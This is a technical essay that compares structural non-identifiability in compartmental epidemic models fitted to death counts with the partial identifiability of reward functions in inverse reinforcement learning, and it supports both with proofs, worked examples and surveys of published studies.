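# Structural non-identifiability in epidemic models fitted to deaths and in rewards inferred from behaviour

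## Background: inferring hidden quantities from what they produce

A model is non-identifiable when two or more settings of its unknown quantities produce exactly the same observations, so more data of the same kind cannot show which setting is right. Epidemiologists face this problem when they use death counts to estimate how contagious and how lethal a disease is, because many sets of parameters can fit the same death curve perfectly. Machine-learning researchers face it in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The reward function gives the numbers that researchers assume the agent is trying to accumulate, and many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

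To make the resemblance precise, we need a model from each field and a common definition of what it means for data to determine a quantity.

### The epidemic model

A compartment model divides a population into states and uses differential equations to describe how people move between them. The most basic version has three states: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R), the last of which holds everyone who can no longer catch the disease or pass it on. Dankwa, Brouwer and Donnelly (2022), in *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission*, give its equations for a population of constant size N:

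$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa I$$

(They write γ for the removal rate. The letter κ avoids a clash with the discount factor of reinforcement learning, which is also γ.)

The transmission rate β is the rate at which a person has contacts, multiplied by the probability that a contact with an infectious person passes the infection on. If β is 0.4 per day and one percent of the population is infectious, each susceptible person has a 0.4 percent chance of catching the disease that day. The removal rate κ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious. If κ is 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. In this model R0 is β/κ, so the rates above give an R0 of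 2.

None of the three equations includes deaths. To fit deaths, a modeller has to add the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die of the infection. Its denominator includes people who never took a test, which makes it lower than the death rate among confirmed cases and much harder to measure. The expected number of deaths is 50 for both 10,000 infections at a fatality rate of 0.5 percent and 5,000 infections at 1 percent. It is less obvious whether a whole curve of deaths over time leaves the same ambiguity as a single total, and answering that requires a proof.

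A modeller also rarely knows how many people were infectious on day one, or what fraction of the population could catch the disease (the initially susceptible share). Dankwa and colleagues treat these starting values as unknown parameters alongside the rates. They also treat N as unknown, because under-reporting of cases can make the appropriate N for the equations differ from any census figure.

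### The agent model

IRL usually describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that say which state is likely to follow from each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A commuter's trip to work will do as an example. The states are the stations at which the commuter might be standing and the actions are the trains on offer. The transition probabilities include the risk of missing a connection. The reward might be minus one for every minute spent travelling. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value. The agent's aim is to make the expected discounted sum as large as possible:

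$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

A policy is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which an agent picks an action in each state. A commuter who takes the direct train on seven mornings out of ten and the connecting train on the other three has a policy, even if they couldn't describe it.

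Real commuters do not always take the best train. Most IRL methods allow for this with a noisily optimal agent, which chooses better actions more often, with probabilities exponential in their value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the immediate reward plus the expected discounted later rewards, and λ sets the amount of noise. If one train is worth −30 and the other −32, a commuter with λ = 2 takes the better one on about 73 percent of mornings. The figure is 98 percent at λ = 0.5 and 55 percent at λ = 10.

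This agent has two versions, which compute Q differently. In the Boltzmann-rational version, Q assumes perfect choices from the next step onwards. The entropy-regularised version adds a bonus for keeping one's choices random, so it tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if no connection fails. A perfect optimiser might take the faster route, while a traveller who knows that plans can go wrong may well prefer the direct train.

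Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem by inferring the reward from observed states and actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists people who face this task: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts with records of redeemed coupons, and health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. They all have a log of choices but never observe a reward. To infer rewards from these choices, they have to assume a decision rule, a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy.

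### When data fix a parameter

Structural identifiability asks whether unlimited, noise-free data of a given type would fix a model's parameters uniquely. Write $p$ for the list of unknown parameters and $y(t, p)$ for the output that an observer would record at time $t$ if those were the true values. The model is structurally identifiable from that output if

$$y(t, \hat{p}) = y(t, p) \ \text{ for all } t \quad \text{implies} \quad \hat{p} = p$$

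A model is structurally identifiable if no two different parameter vectors give the same output. Dankwa and colleagues also apply this test to each parameter separately, because data can determine one parameter but not another. They distinguish global identifiability, where only one value in the whole range fits, from local identifiability, where only one value fits within some neighbourhood. In $y = a^2 t$, for example, $a$ is locally but not globally identifiable, because $a$ and $-a$ give the same line.

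The simplest example of non-identifiability is the model $y = abt$. It describes a dripping tap, where $a$ is the number of drops per minute, $b$ is the volume of a drop, and $y$ is the volume of water in the bucket after $t$ minutes. Sixty drops a minute of 0.05 millilitres each fill the bucket at 3 millilitres a minute, and so do thirty drops of 0.1 millilitres. Someone who measures only the water can learn the product $ab$ exactly but not $a$ or $b$ separately, no matter how long or how precisely they measure. The product is an identifiable combination, a function of the parameters that the data determine even when they do not determine the parameters themselves. Counting the drops for one minute would give $a$, and dividing $ab$ by $a$ would then give $b$.

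Identifiable combinations are often harder to spot than this. Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, work through a system with two hidden variables, $x_1' = a x_2$ and $x_2' = -b x_1$, of which an observer sees only $y = x_1 + c$. Eliminating the hidden variables leaves a single equation in the output:

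$$y'' + ab\,y - abc = 0$$

The parameters enter it only through $ab$ and $abc$. Dividing $abc$ by $ab$ gives $c$, but only the product of $a$ and $b$ can be determined, not their separate values. Software can do the same elimination on much larger epidemic models, where nobody would find the combinations by eye.

Practical identifiability depends instead on whether the finite, noisy data at hand fix the parameters well enough to use. Suppose the tap is slowly closing, so that the volume is $3t - ct^2$ millilitres. A perfect record of the volume fixes $c$, so $c$ is structurally identifiable. But if $c$ is 0.1, it reduces the volume by only a tenth of a millilitre in the first minute, which is too little to detect on a kitchen scale that reads to the nearest gram. After ten minutes the shortfall is 10 millilitres, which the same scale detects easily. A longer run or a better instrument can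 solve this problem, but neither can separate $a$ from $b$ in $y = abt$. Dankwa and colleagues note that structural identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for practical identifiability.

Both ideas assume that the model has the right form. Structural identifiability in particular assumes equations without error, so a model can pass the test even if its equations are wrong.

### The form the two problems share

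Both problems start from a map. Call it $F$: it takes hidden quantities $\theta$ and returns what an ideal observer would see.

| | Epidemic fitted to deaths | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantities | Transmission rate, removal rate, infection fatality rate, starting values | The reward for each action in each state |
| What the analyst assumes | The equations of the compartment model | The decision rule and, usually, the transitions and discount factor |
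| What the analyst sees | Deaths over time | Actions in each state |
| Unlimited, noise-free data | The exact death curve | The exact policy |

If $F$ maps several inputs to the same output, the observer cannot tell from that output which input produced it. An indistinguishable set consists of all the parameter sets or reward functions that produce exactly the same observations. An identifiable combination is any function of $\theta$ that is constant on each indistinguishable set.

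IRL researchers already write their problem this way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies, and describes the ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward that leave the policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats the reward as a latent parameter and borrows the term "partial identifiability" from statistics. The bottom row of the table also has a counterpart in IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates estimating a policy from observed actions, which can be done by counting actions in each state if the agent visits every state often enough, from inferring rewards once the policy is known. An epidemiologist would call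 the first a practical identifiability problem and the second a structural one.

The ultimatum game presents a problem similar to the dripping tap. One player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton models a responder who rejects low offers for two reasons: a dislike of unfairness (with strength F) and an expectation that a tough reputation will pay off later (with strength I). The responder's choices depend only on F + I. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 refuses any offer below a fifth of the pot, and so does one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15, so we cannot distinguish them by their choices, however many games they play.

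Still, the shared form is a weak similarity, because any function that is not one-to-one has it, including the squaring of a number. The two fields can share definitions, but a theorem about death curves does not automatically apply to rewards. The size and shape of the indistinguishable sets matter more, and they have to be derived from the equations of each problem.

### Where the two problems came from

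Richard Bellman, the mathematician behind dynamic programming, worked on both inferring objectives from behaviour and structural identifiability. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions would make a given policy optimal, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept of structural identifiability in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how far input and output measurements can reveal a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartment models.

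Cao and colleagues trace the inverse control problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered by observing an optimal controller. In the 1970s, economists studied related questions about inferring utilities from choices. Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998 and, according to Cao and colleagues, already noted that it was ill-posed. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue, and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This rule of thumb selects one reward from the set, but it does not make the data any better at distinguishing between the rewards.

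Different fields can work on the same problem for decades without noticing. Kang, for example, proves that the standard model of dynamic choice in econometrics and the entropy-regularised version of IRL are, under suitable scaling, the same probabilistic model. Nobody seems to have attempted anything similar for IRL and epidemic fitting, or even to have compared their ambiguities directly. The nearest work, by Adams, Beling and Mortveit, applies IRL to simulated people in a COVID-like epidemic to summarise their behaviour as reward functions and find which individual attributes are associated with the course of the outbreak. A comparison of the two ambiguities therefore has to draw on two separate literatures.

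### What a comparison has to settle

The hidden quantities combine as a product in the tap example and as a sum in the ultimatum game. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two ambiguities have the same form. A death curve and a policy are much more complex than a volume of water or a cut-off for offers. The set of parameter values that produce the same death curve, or of rewards that produce the same policy, might be a line along which two parameters trade off, or it might have as many dimensions as the agent has states.

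Dankwa and colleagues examined 26 combinations of model structure and data type, and found that epidemic models with several types of data generally had more identifiable parameters than models with one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* suggests that combining data sources may also help with inferring rewards, since different sources may carry complementary information. But an antibody survey comes close to measuring a hidden quantity, the share of people who have been infected, while watching an agent in a second environment only shows the observer another consequence of the reward.

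Members of an indistinguishable set can make different predictions when conditions change. If they all predicted the same future, the ambiguity would be harmless for forecasting. Skalse and Abate similarly note that copying an agent does not require knowing its true reward, but understanding its motives does. Dankwa and colleagues cite a dengue model in which two parameter sets fitted the recorded cases about equally well but gave very different forecasts once an intervention began. In Clifton's example, different explanations of the responder's behaviour fit the earlier games exactly equally well. If both players know that a game will be played only once, reputation is worth nothing and only F counts. A proposer who leans too heavily towards the reputation explanation will then offer too little, and the responder will refuse, leaving both with nothing, no matter how many earlier games the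 proposer had watched.

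## Proofs about epidemics: what a death curve fixes and leaves free

Fitting the three-state epidemic model to deaths usually means estimating four quantities: the transmission rate, the removal rate, the infection fatality rate and the initially susceptible share. Even a complete, noise-free death curve determines only three numbers. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and gives the exact form of the remaining trade-off between the four quantities.

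### Three numbers from one curve

Write φ for the infection fatality rate and $s_0$ for the initially susceptible share, and suppose that the population size N is known. People leave the infectious state at a rate of κI per day and a fraction φ of them die, so the expected number of daily deaths is

$$Y = \varphi \kappa I$$

Since φ and κ are constant, deaths grow or shrink in the same proportion as infectious people. Dividing the equation for I by I therefore gives the growth rate of deaths:

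$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \frac{I'}{I} = \frac{\beta S}{N} - \kappa$$

Nobody observes S, but it depends on past deaths in a simple way. The equation for susceptible people is $S'/S = -\beta I/N$, and I equals $Y/(\varphi\kappa)$. Integrating from day zero, with C for cumulative deaths since then, gives $S = s_0 N \exp(-\beta C/(N\varphi\kappa))$. Putting this into the growth rate leaves an equation in deaths alone:

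$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = a\,e^{-bC} - \kappa, \qquad a = \beta s_0, \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{N\varphi\kappa}$$

The parameters enter only through a, b and κ. Two epidemics with the same a, b, κ and number of deaths on day one have the same number of deaths on every later day.

The curve also determines a, b and κ. Suppose that in a city of one million people the growth rate of deaths is 0.300 per day at the start, −0.016 per day after 2,000 deaths, and −0.132 per day after 4,000. The growth rate falls by 0.316 over the first 2,000 deaths and by 0.116 over the next 2,000. The second drop is 0.368, or $e^{-1}$, times the first, so 2,000 deaths add one to bC and b is 0.0005. The first drop equals a(1 − 0.368), so a is 0.5. The starting growth rate is a − κ, so κ is 0.2.

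That settles κ, but β, $s_0$ and φ remain, with only a and b to determine them. Multiply β by any number c, divide $s_0$ by c and multiply φ by c. Both a and b stay the same, so the parameter sets

$$(\beta,\ s_0,\ \varphi) \quad \text{and} \quad (c\beta,\ s_0/c,\ c\varphi)$$

produce identical deaths, as long as we also divide the number of people infectious on day one by c. The only limits on c are that $s_0/c$ and cφ must remain shares between 0 and 1.

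Two useful combinations of parameters are therefore identifiable. One is $\beta s_0/\kappa$, the average number of people a case infects at the start of the epidemic, given existing immunity. The other is $N\varphi s_0$, the number of deaths if everyone initially susceptible caught the disease, which is $a/(b\kappa)$, or 5,000, in the city above. In logarithms, the indistinguishable set is a straight line along which $\log \beta$ and $\log \varphi$ rise together while $\log s_0$ falls, as in the dripping tap example but with one more parameter.

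### Two epidemics with the same deaths

The city's death curve could have come from either of these epidemics:

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removal rate κ, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Initially susceptible share | 100% | 50% |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Infectious people on day one | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths per day at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
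| Deaths per day at the peak | about 233 | about 233 |
| Total deaths | about 4,460 | about 4,460 |
| R0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Herd immunity threshold | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the population infected | about 89% | about 45% |

The last row follows from the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, $1 - z = e^{-2.5z}$, where z is the share of initially susceptible people who eventually catch the disease. The 2.5 is $\beta s_0/\kappa$, which is the same in A and B, so z is about 0.89 in both. That is 89 percent of the whole city in A and 89 percent of half the city in B, where the fatality rate is twice as high.

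The herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the share of people who must be immune before each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Deaths peak on the same day in both epidemics, after about 1,830 people have died. By then epidemic A has infected 60 percent of the city. Epidemic B has infected 30 percent, but half the city was already immune before it began, so it has also just reached its threshold.

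An antibody survey could tell A from B, but its timing matters. Before the outbreak, it would find no immunity in A and 50 percent in B. After the outbreak, a test that cannot distinguish old infections from new ones would find 89 percent in A and 95 percent in B, a gap small enough for an imperfect test to miss.

A death curve fixes even less early in an epidemic. While few people have died, bC is close to zero, the exponential is close to one, and deaths grow at a rate of approximately a − κ. By the time 20 people have died in the example, growth has slowed only from 0.300 to 0.295 per day. About six people are then dying each day, and chance alone often moves such a count by two or three. A modeller at that stage cannot tell a = 0.5 and κ = 0.2 from a = 0.4 and κ = 0.1, or from a = 0.8 and κ = 0.5. The first case infects 2.5 others on average under the first pair, 4 under the second and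 1.6 under the third. Anyone who fits the first weeks of an outbreak faces this problem, which is a failure of practical identifiability, as with the slowly closing tap. The trade-off between β, $s_0$ and φ is structural and remains even with data from the whole epidemic.

### Transmission that changes over time

The derivation so far assumes that β is constant, but in a real epidemic β changes as people stay at home, governments close schools, and the weather shifts. If β can follow any path over time, the death curve fixes even less.

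Take any smooth death curve and choose a fatality rate. The number of infectious people must then have been $I = Y/(\varphi\kappa)$. New infections per day must have been I' + κI, because they have to cover both the change in I and the people who left. Subtracting these infections from the initially susceptible population gives S(t). The transmission rate that ties it all together is

$$\beta(t) = \frac{N\,(I' + \kappa I)}{S\,I}$$

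With this β(t), the model reproduces the death curve exactly. The construction works for any fatality rate that meets a few conditions.

New infections cannot be negative, so deaths cannot fall faster than the rate κ. With κ = 0.2, a death curve that falls by 30 percent a day would contradict the model. This condition doesn't involve the fatality rate φ, so a curve that meets it for one value of φ meets it for all values.

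Susceptible people must not run out either. This requires

$$\varphi\, s_0 N > C(t) + \frac{Y(t) - Y(0)}{\kappa}$$

throughout the record. The right-hand side is the number of deaths, past and still to come, from everyone infected since day one. Once the epidemic is over it is practically the final death toll. In the city of one million with everyone susceptible at the start, φ must exceed about 0.446 percent. There is no upper limit short of 100 percent.

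The next table applies the construction to the same death curve, with κ = 0.2 and everyone initially susceptible:

| Fatality rate chosen | Share infected by the end | β at the start | β at the peak of deaths | β at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6.6 |
| 0.5% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 22% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The same deaths result whether the fatality rate is 0.5 percent and the epidemic ends because it runs out of people to infect, or the rate is 1 percent and it ends mostly because transmission falls by four-fifths, as it might if people sharply reduced their contacts. The top row fits the deaths perfectly, but an epidemiologist would reject it because nothing ordinary makes a disease thirteen times as transmissible during one outbreak. That judgement rests on knowledge of how people and pathogens behave, not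 on the death data.

When β can vary over time, the death curve determines β(t) once φ, $s_0$ and κ are chosen, so the indistinguishable set has only three dimensions even though β is a whole function. Knowing $s_0$ is enough to determine φ when the rates are constant, but not when β(t) is free. The four rows of the table have the same $s_0$ and κ but different values of φ.

Knowing the shape of β(t) tells us the timing of transmission but not its scale. If β follows a yearly cycle, for example, we can multiply every value of β by c, divide $s_0$ by c and multiply φ by c without changing the deaths.

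### The same theorem for reported cases

Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025), in *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, prove the constant-rate result for reported cases instead of deaths. In their model, a fraction p of infections is reported, a fraction π of the population is immune at the start, and the removal rate is known from other studies. Reported and unreported cases may transmit at different rates, for instance because people who test positive stay at home. The data do not show who infected whom, so only the weighted average of the two rates, β, matters.

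Their theorem says that two parameter sets give the same curve of reported infectious people, from the same starting number, exactly when

$$\frac{\beta_1}{p_1} = \frac{\beta_2}{p_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta_1(1-\pi_1) = \beta_2(1-\pi_2)$$

For the proof, they eliminate everything unobserved from the model, which leaves one equation for the number of reported infectious people, $I_r$:

$$I_r' = I_r\left[\beta(1-\pi) - \frac{\beta}{p}\frac{I_r(0)}{N}\right]\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{pN}\int_0^t I_r\,du\right) - \kappa I_r$$

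If two parameter sets give the same $I_r$, the two versions of this equation must agree at every moment. At time zero the exponential equals one, so the square brackets must be equal. Cancelling them leaves the exponentials, which agree at all later times only if β/p is the same in both sets. Substituting this into the brackets gives the condition on β(1 − π). The same steps in reverse prove the converse. As a corollary, if one of the three parameters is known, the curve determines the other two.

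A fatality rate can replace the reporting fraction in the equations because reported cases are a constant fraction p of all infections and fatal cases are a constant fraction φ. Counting deaths is in effect surveillance that detects one infection in 200, or one in 100, with a delay. Replacing p with φ turns β/p into β/φ, which the death curve fixes through *b*, and β(1 − π) equals *a* if we ignore the few people infectious on day one. The death-curve derivation also recovers the removal rate from the curve instead of assuming it.

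To illustrate the theorem, Bergström and colleagues print two parameter sets that are supposed to give identical curves. The first has p = 0.4, π = 0.3 and β = 1.9. In the version dated 9 June 2025, the second has p = 0.24, π = 0 and β = 1.14. This pair breaks their own conditions, because β/p is 4.75 in both sets but β(1 − π) is 1.33 in the first and 1.14 in the second. Since the removal rate in the example is 1, the first epidemic would initially grow at a rate of 0.33 and the second at only 0.14. With π = 0, the second set needs p = 0.28 and β = 1.33 to satisfy both conditions. The error doesn't affect the proof, and the corrected example still shows that a modeller who ignores prior immunity would underestimate R0, at 1.33 instead of 1.9.

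Bergström and colleagues then used 100 simulated epidemics in a population of 10,000 to test whether a population survey solves the problem. In these simulations, unlike in the equations, each infection and recovery happens at a random time. The true values were those of the first parameter set. From each epidemic they took the early growth rate and the final share of the population reported as infected, which give two equations for three unknowns. A random sample of 1,000 people supplied the missing information by measuring either immunity before the epidemic or the fraction of infectious people who had been reported at the peak.

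| | True value | Mean estimate (standard deviation), immunity sampled | Mean estimate (standard deviation), reporting sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction p | 0.4 | 0.407 (0.037) | 0.399 (0.025) |
| Initially immune share π | 0.3 | 0.298 (0.016) | 0.282 (0.079) |
| R0 | 1.9 | 1.898 (0.091) | 1.884 (0.274) |

Both surveys bring the average estimates close to the truth, but sampling immunity gives an R0 estimate about three times as precise as sampling current infectiousness. Bergström and colleagues explain that when 30 percent of the population is immune, a random sample contains many immune people, but far fewer people are infectious at any one moment, even at the peak. The corollary treats the two kinds of survey as equally good, but a health agency that can fund only one should favour the immunity survey.

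The simulations also made inference easier in other ways. The same model was used to generate and analyse the data, the removal rate was known, and the data covered the whole epidemic. The reporting fraction was also constant, which Bergström and colleagues call a limitation because testing policies change. They suggest that if the fraction varied, repeated surveys during the outbreak would probably be necessary. Similarly, the fatality rate may fall as treatment improves, or rise when the infection reaches nursing homes. If φ can vary freely, any epidemic with enough infectious people to account for each day's deaths fits the curve.

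### Which data the surveys of models tested

Real epidemic models have more than three states. Several groups have used software to check which parameters of these larger models are identifiable, but they rarely considered the case where deaths are the only data.

*Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Massonis, Banga and Villaverde, 2020) is the largest survey. They collected 36 model structures from the literature, of which 17 extend the three-state model and 19 add a state for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They made 255 versions of these by choosing different outputs and letting different parameters vary over time. For each version, they computed repeated time derivatives of the output and checked whether each unknown affects them independently. This tests only local identifiability.

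The transmission rate was identifiable in 59 of the 98 versions without the additional state and in 101 of the 157 versions with it. The number of recovered people could almost never be determined unless it was measured directly. Most of the outputs were counts of infectious, quarantined, hospitalised or recovered people, sometimes combined with deaths. But at least three structures have a version whose only output appears, from its equations, to be deaths.

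Massonis and colleagues analysed the model that a group at Oxford fitted to deaths in March 2020. They found its transmission and recovery rates identifiable, but not the share of people at risk of severe disease or the probability that such a person dies. Deaths in the model depend on those two quantities only through their product, so no death curve could separate them.

Massonis and colleagues also analysed a model that includes quarantine. With deaths as the only output, just two of its six parameters were identifiable: the rate at which exposed people become infectious and the rate at which infectious people enter quarantine. The scaling by c explains this result. It multiplies the transmission rate and the death rate by c, and divides the numbers of susceptible, exposed, infectious and quarantined people by c. The two recovery rates fall just enough that people still leave each state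 as quickly as before. Deaths stay the same even though four parameters have changed, and the other two are the identifiable ones. When the number of people in quarantine was added as a second output, all six parameters became identifiable, because dividing that number by c would change the output.

In the third structure, people can pass on the infection both before and after they enter the infectious state. Deaths alone identified none of its six parameters, because two independent scalings together change all of them. One works like the scaling in the quarantine model, and the other trades the number of exposed people against the rate at which they become infectious.

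Massonis and colleagues also report findings that seem to contradict the result on changing transmission. In the models without an exposed state, letting β vary over time did not affect whether it was identifiable, and in some models letting another rate vary made more parameters identifiable. They explain that a constant parameter cannot compensate for changes in a varying one, so the variation can break a trade-off between them. But they assume that rates change smoothly and, for some models, that all derivatives beyond a certain order are zero, which makes the rate a polynomial in time. A polynomial of low degree has only a few coefficients and generally cannot match the β(t) that an alternative fatality rate requires. The identifiability comes from this restriction on β, so the estimate is justified only if the modeller has grounds for the restriction.

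Dankwa and colleagues analysed new infections, the share of people currently infectious, and counts of disease-carrying animals such as mosquitoes. They did not analyse deaths, but their results still bear on the death curve. With N unknown, new infections alone determine β/N but not β. In the three-state model, determining how many people were immune at the start required both new infections and the infectious share. They also repeated the analysis with the duration of each stage of the disease already known, and in the basic models this made no unidentifiable parameter identifiable. The same holds for deaths. Even a very precise clinical measurement of κ would not help, because κ plays no part in the trade-off between β, $s_0$ and φ.

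Two tutorials come closer to the problem of fitting deaths because their model includes deaths explicitly. Chowell, Dahal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural identifiability analysis of epidemic models based on differential equations*, and Liyanage and colleagues analyse the same system, in which infectious people recover at a rate γ or die at a rate δ, so the fatality rate is δ/(γ + δ), and the population shrinks as people die. Both groups find that new cases alone identify the rate of leaving the exposed state, the ratio β/δ and the sum γ + δ, but not β, γ or δ. If all the starting values are also known, Liyanage and colleagues find every parameter identifiable, but the software Chowell and colleagues used could not finish that calculation. With both new cases and deaths, both groups find everything identifiable even when the starting values are unknown.

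Neither tutorial tests whether deaths alone identify the parameters, but the scaling shows that they don't. Suppose β and δ are multiplied by c, γ is reduced to keep γ + δ the same, and the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people are divided by c, with people who are already immune making up the difference. The total population and the deaths stay the same on every day, but the fatality rate is c times as high. So cases and deaths together identify the parameters in this model, but neither series does so alone.

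Fitting a model to two data series does not always make R0 identifiable. *A Modified PINN Approach for Identifiable Compartmental Models in Epidemiology* (Hu, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that separates confirmed from unconfirmed infections. With confirmed cases as the only data, neither R0 nor the fatality rate is identifiable. Adding deaths makes both identifiable if confirmed and unconfirmed patients die at the same rate. If only confirmed patients can die, the deaths add no information about unconfirmed patients, and R0 remains unidentifiable. R0 is also unidentifiable if the two groups have separate fatality rates and the rate for unconfirmed patients is unknown, even when the records list each group's deaths separately. Two data series help when they share a parameter, which in this model requires an assumption about untested patients.

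| | Outputs tested | Deaths alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bergström and colleagues | Reported cases | No, but the theorem carries over |
| Massonis and colleagues | Many, in 255 versions | Apparently in three structures |
| Dankwa and colleagues | New infections, infectious share, vector counts | No |
| Chowell and colleagues; Liyanage and colleagues | New cases; new cases with deaths | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Confirmed cases; confirmed cases with deaths | No |

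Adding an exposed state creates another ambiguity that the three-state model lacks. Suppose that people are infected but not infectious for three days and then infectious for seven. Swapping the two durations fits the death curve equally well, because once β is adjusted to match, deaths depend on the two rates only through their sum and product. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since the swap changes neither R0 nor the fatality rate if $s_0$ is known. It also depends on the type of data. Dankwa and colleagues cite work by Tuncer and Le in which these two parameters were identifiable in one sense from cumulative infections and in another from the number currently infectious.

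### When deaths alone are enough

Deaths determine all the parameters of the three-state model if N and $s_0$ are known, β, κ and φ are constant, and the record covers enough of the epidemic to show how growth slows as deaths accumulate. Then β = a/$s_0$ and φ = β/(bNκ). For a virus new to humans, $s_0 = 1$ may be a reasonable starting assumption, and it would single out epidemic A in the example. Knowing φ instead of $s_0$ is also sufficient.

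The weak point is the assumption that the transmission rate is constant. All the information about the fatality rate comes from b, which measures how quickly growth slows as people die. In a model with constant rates, growth can slow only because susceptible people are running out. Suppose that the true fatality rate is 1 percent, that everyone was susceptible at the start, and that transmission fell by four-fifths because people avoided one another. A modeller who assumes constant rates and $s_0 = 1$ will get a perfect fit, but will conclude that the fatality rate is 0.5 percent and that 89 percent of the city has been infected, when only 45 percent has. Both epidemics produce the same deaths on every day of the record, so more deaths data won't expose the mistake, but an antibody survey at the end would.

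## Proofs about rewards: what a fully known policy fixes and leaves free

With constant rates, a complete death curve leaves one number free in the three-state epidemic model. A complete policy leaves one number free for every state the agent can be in. This holds even if the observer knows the policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the decision rule. (If the decision rule is unknown too, many more rewards fit.)

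### Agents that always choose the best action

A strictly optimal agent never takes an action when a better one is available. If its reward is constant, all actions are equally good, so a constant reward can explain any behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, doesn't change which action is best.

The other rewards that fit have to satisfy a set of inequalities, which Ng and Russell derived in 2000. Write R for a list of rewards, one per state, $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and $P_\pi$ for the matrix under the observed policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

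$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

In words, following the policy is at least as good in every state as taking action a once and then returning to the policy. For example, an agent in one of two states, A or B, can either stay or switch. If its policy is always to move to B and stay there, the inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A), so the reward for B could equal the reward for A or exceed it by any amount.

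When each of the agent's choices is strictly the best one, a small change to any reward does not change the policy. The set of indistinguishable reward functions therefore has as many dimensions as there are rewards.

### Agents that make mistakes

A noisily optimal agent reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much the agent loses by making it. Taking logarithms of the exponential choice rule gives

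$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The policy therefore determines the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. A constant reward is no longer consistent with every policy, since an agent with a constant reward would choose all actions equally often.

The value of an action is still a mixture of the immediate reward and the value of wherever the action leads. Write v(s) for the value of being in state s. For the entropy-regularised agent, the choice rule is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left((Q(s,a) - v(s))/\lambda\right)$. Solving for the reward gives the formula in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, who write f for the reward:

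$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The theorem holds for any policy that gives every action positive probability. For every function v, exactly one reward has v as its value function and produces the observed policy.

The formula shows that every reward behind the policy must have this form. It is harder to prove that an arbitrary v is the value function of the reward built from it. Cao and colleagues consider the largest and smallest differences between v and the true value function across states. The largest is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, both must be zero.

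Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because raising v by the same amount in every state only adds a constant to the reward.

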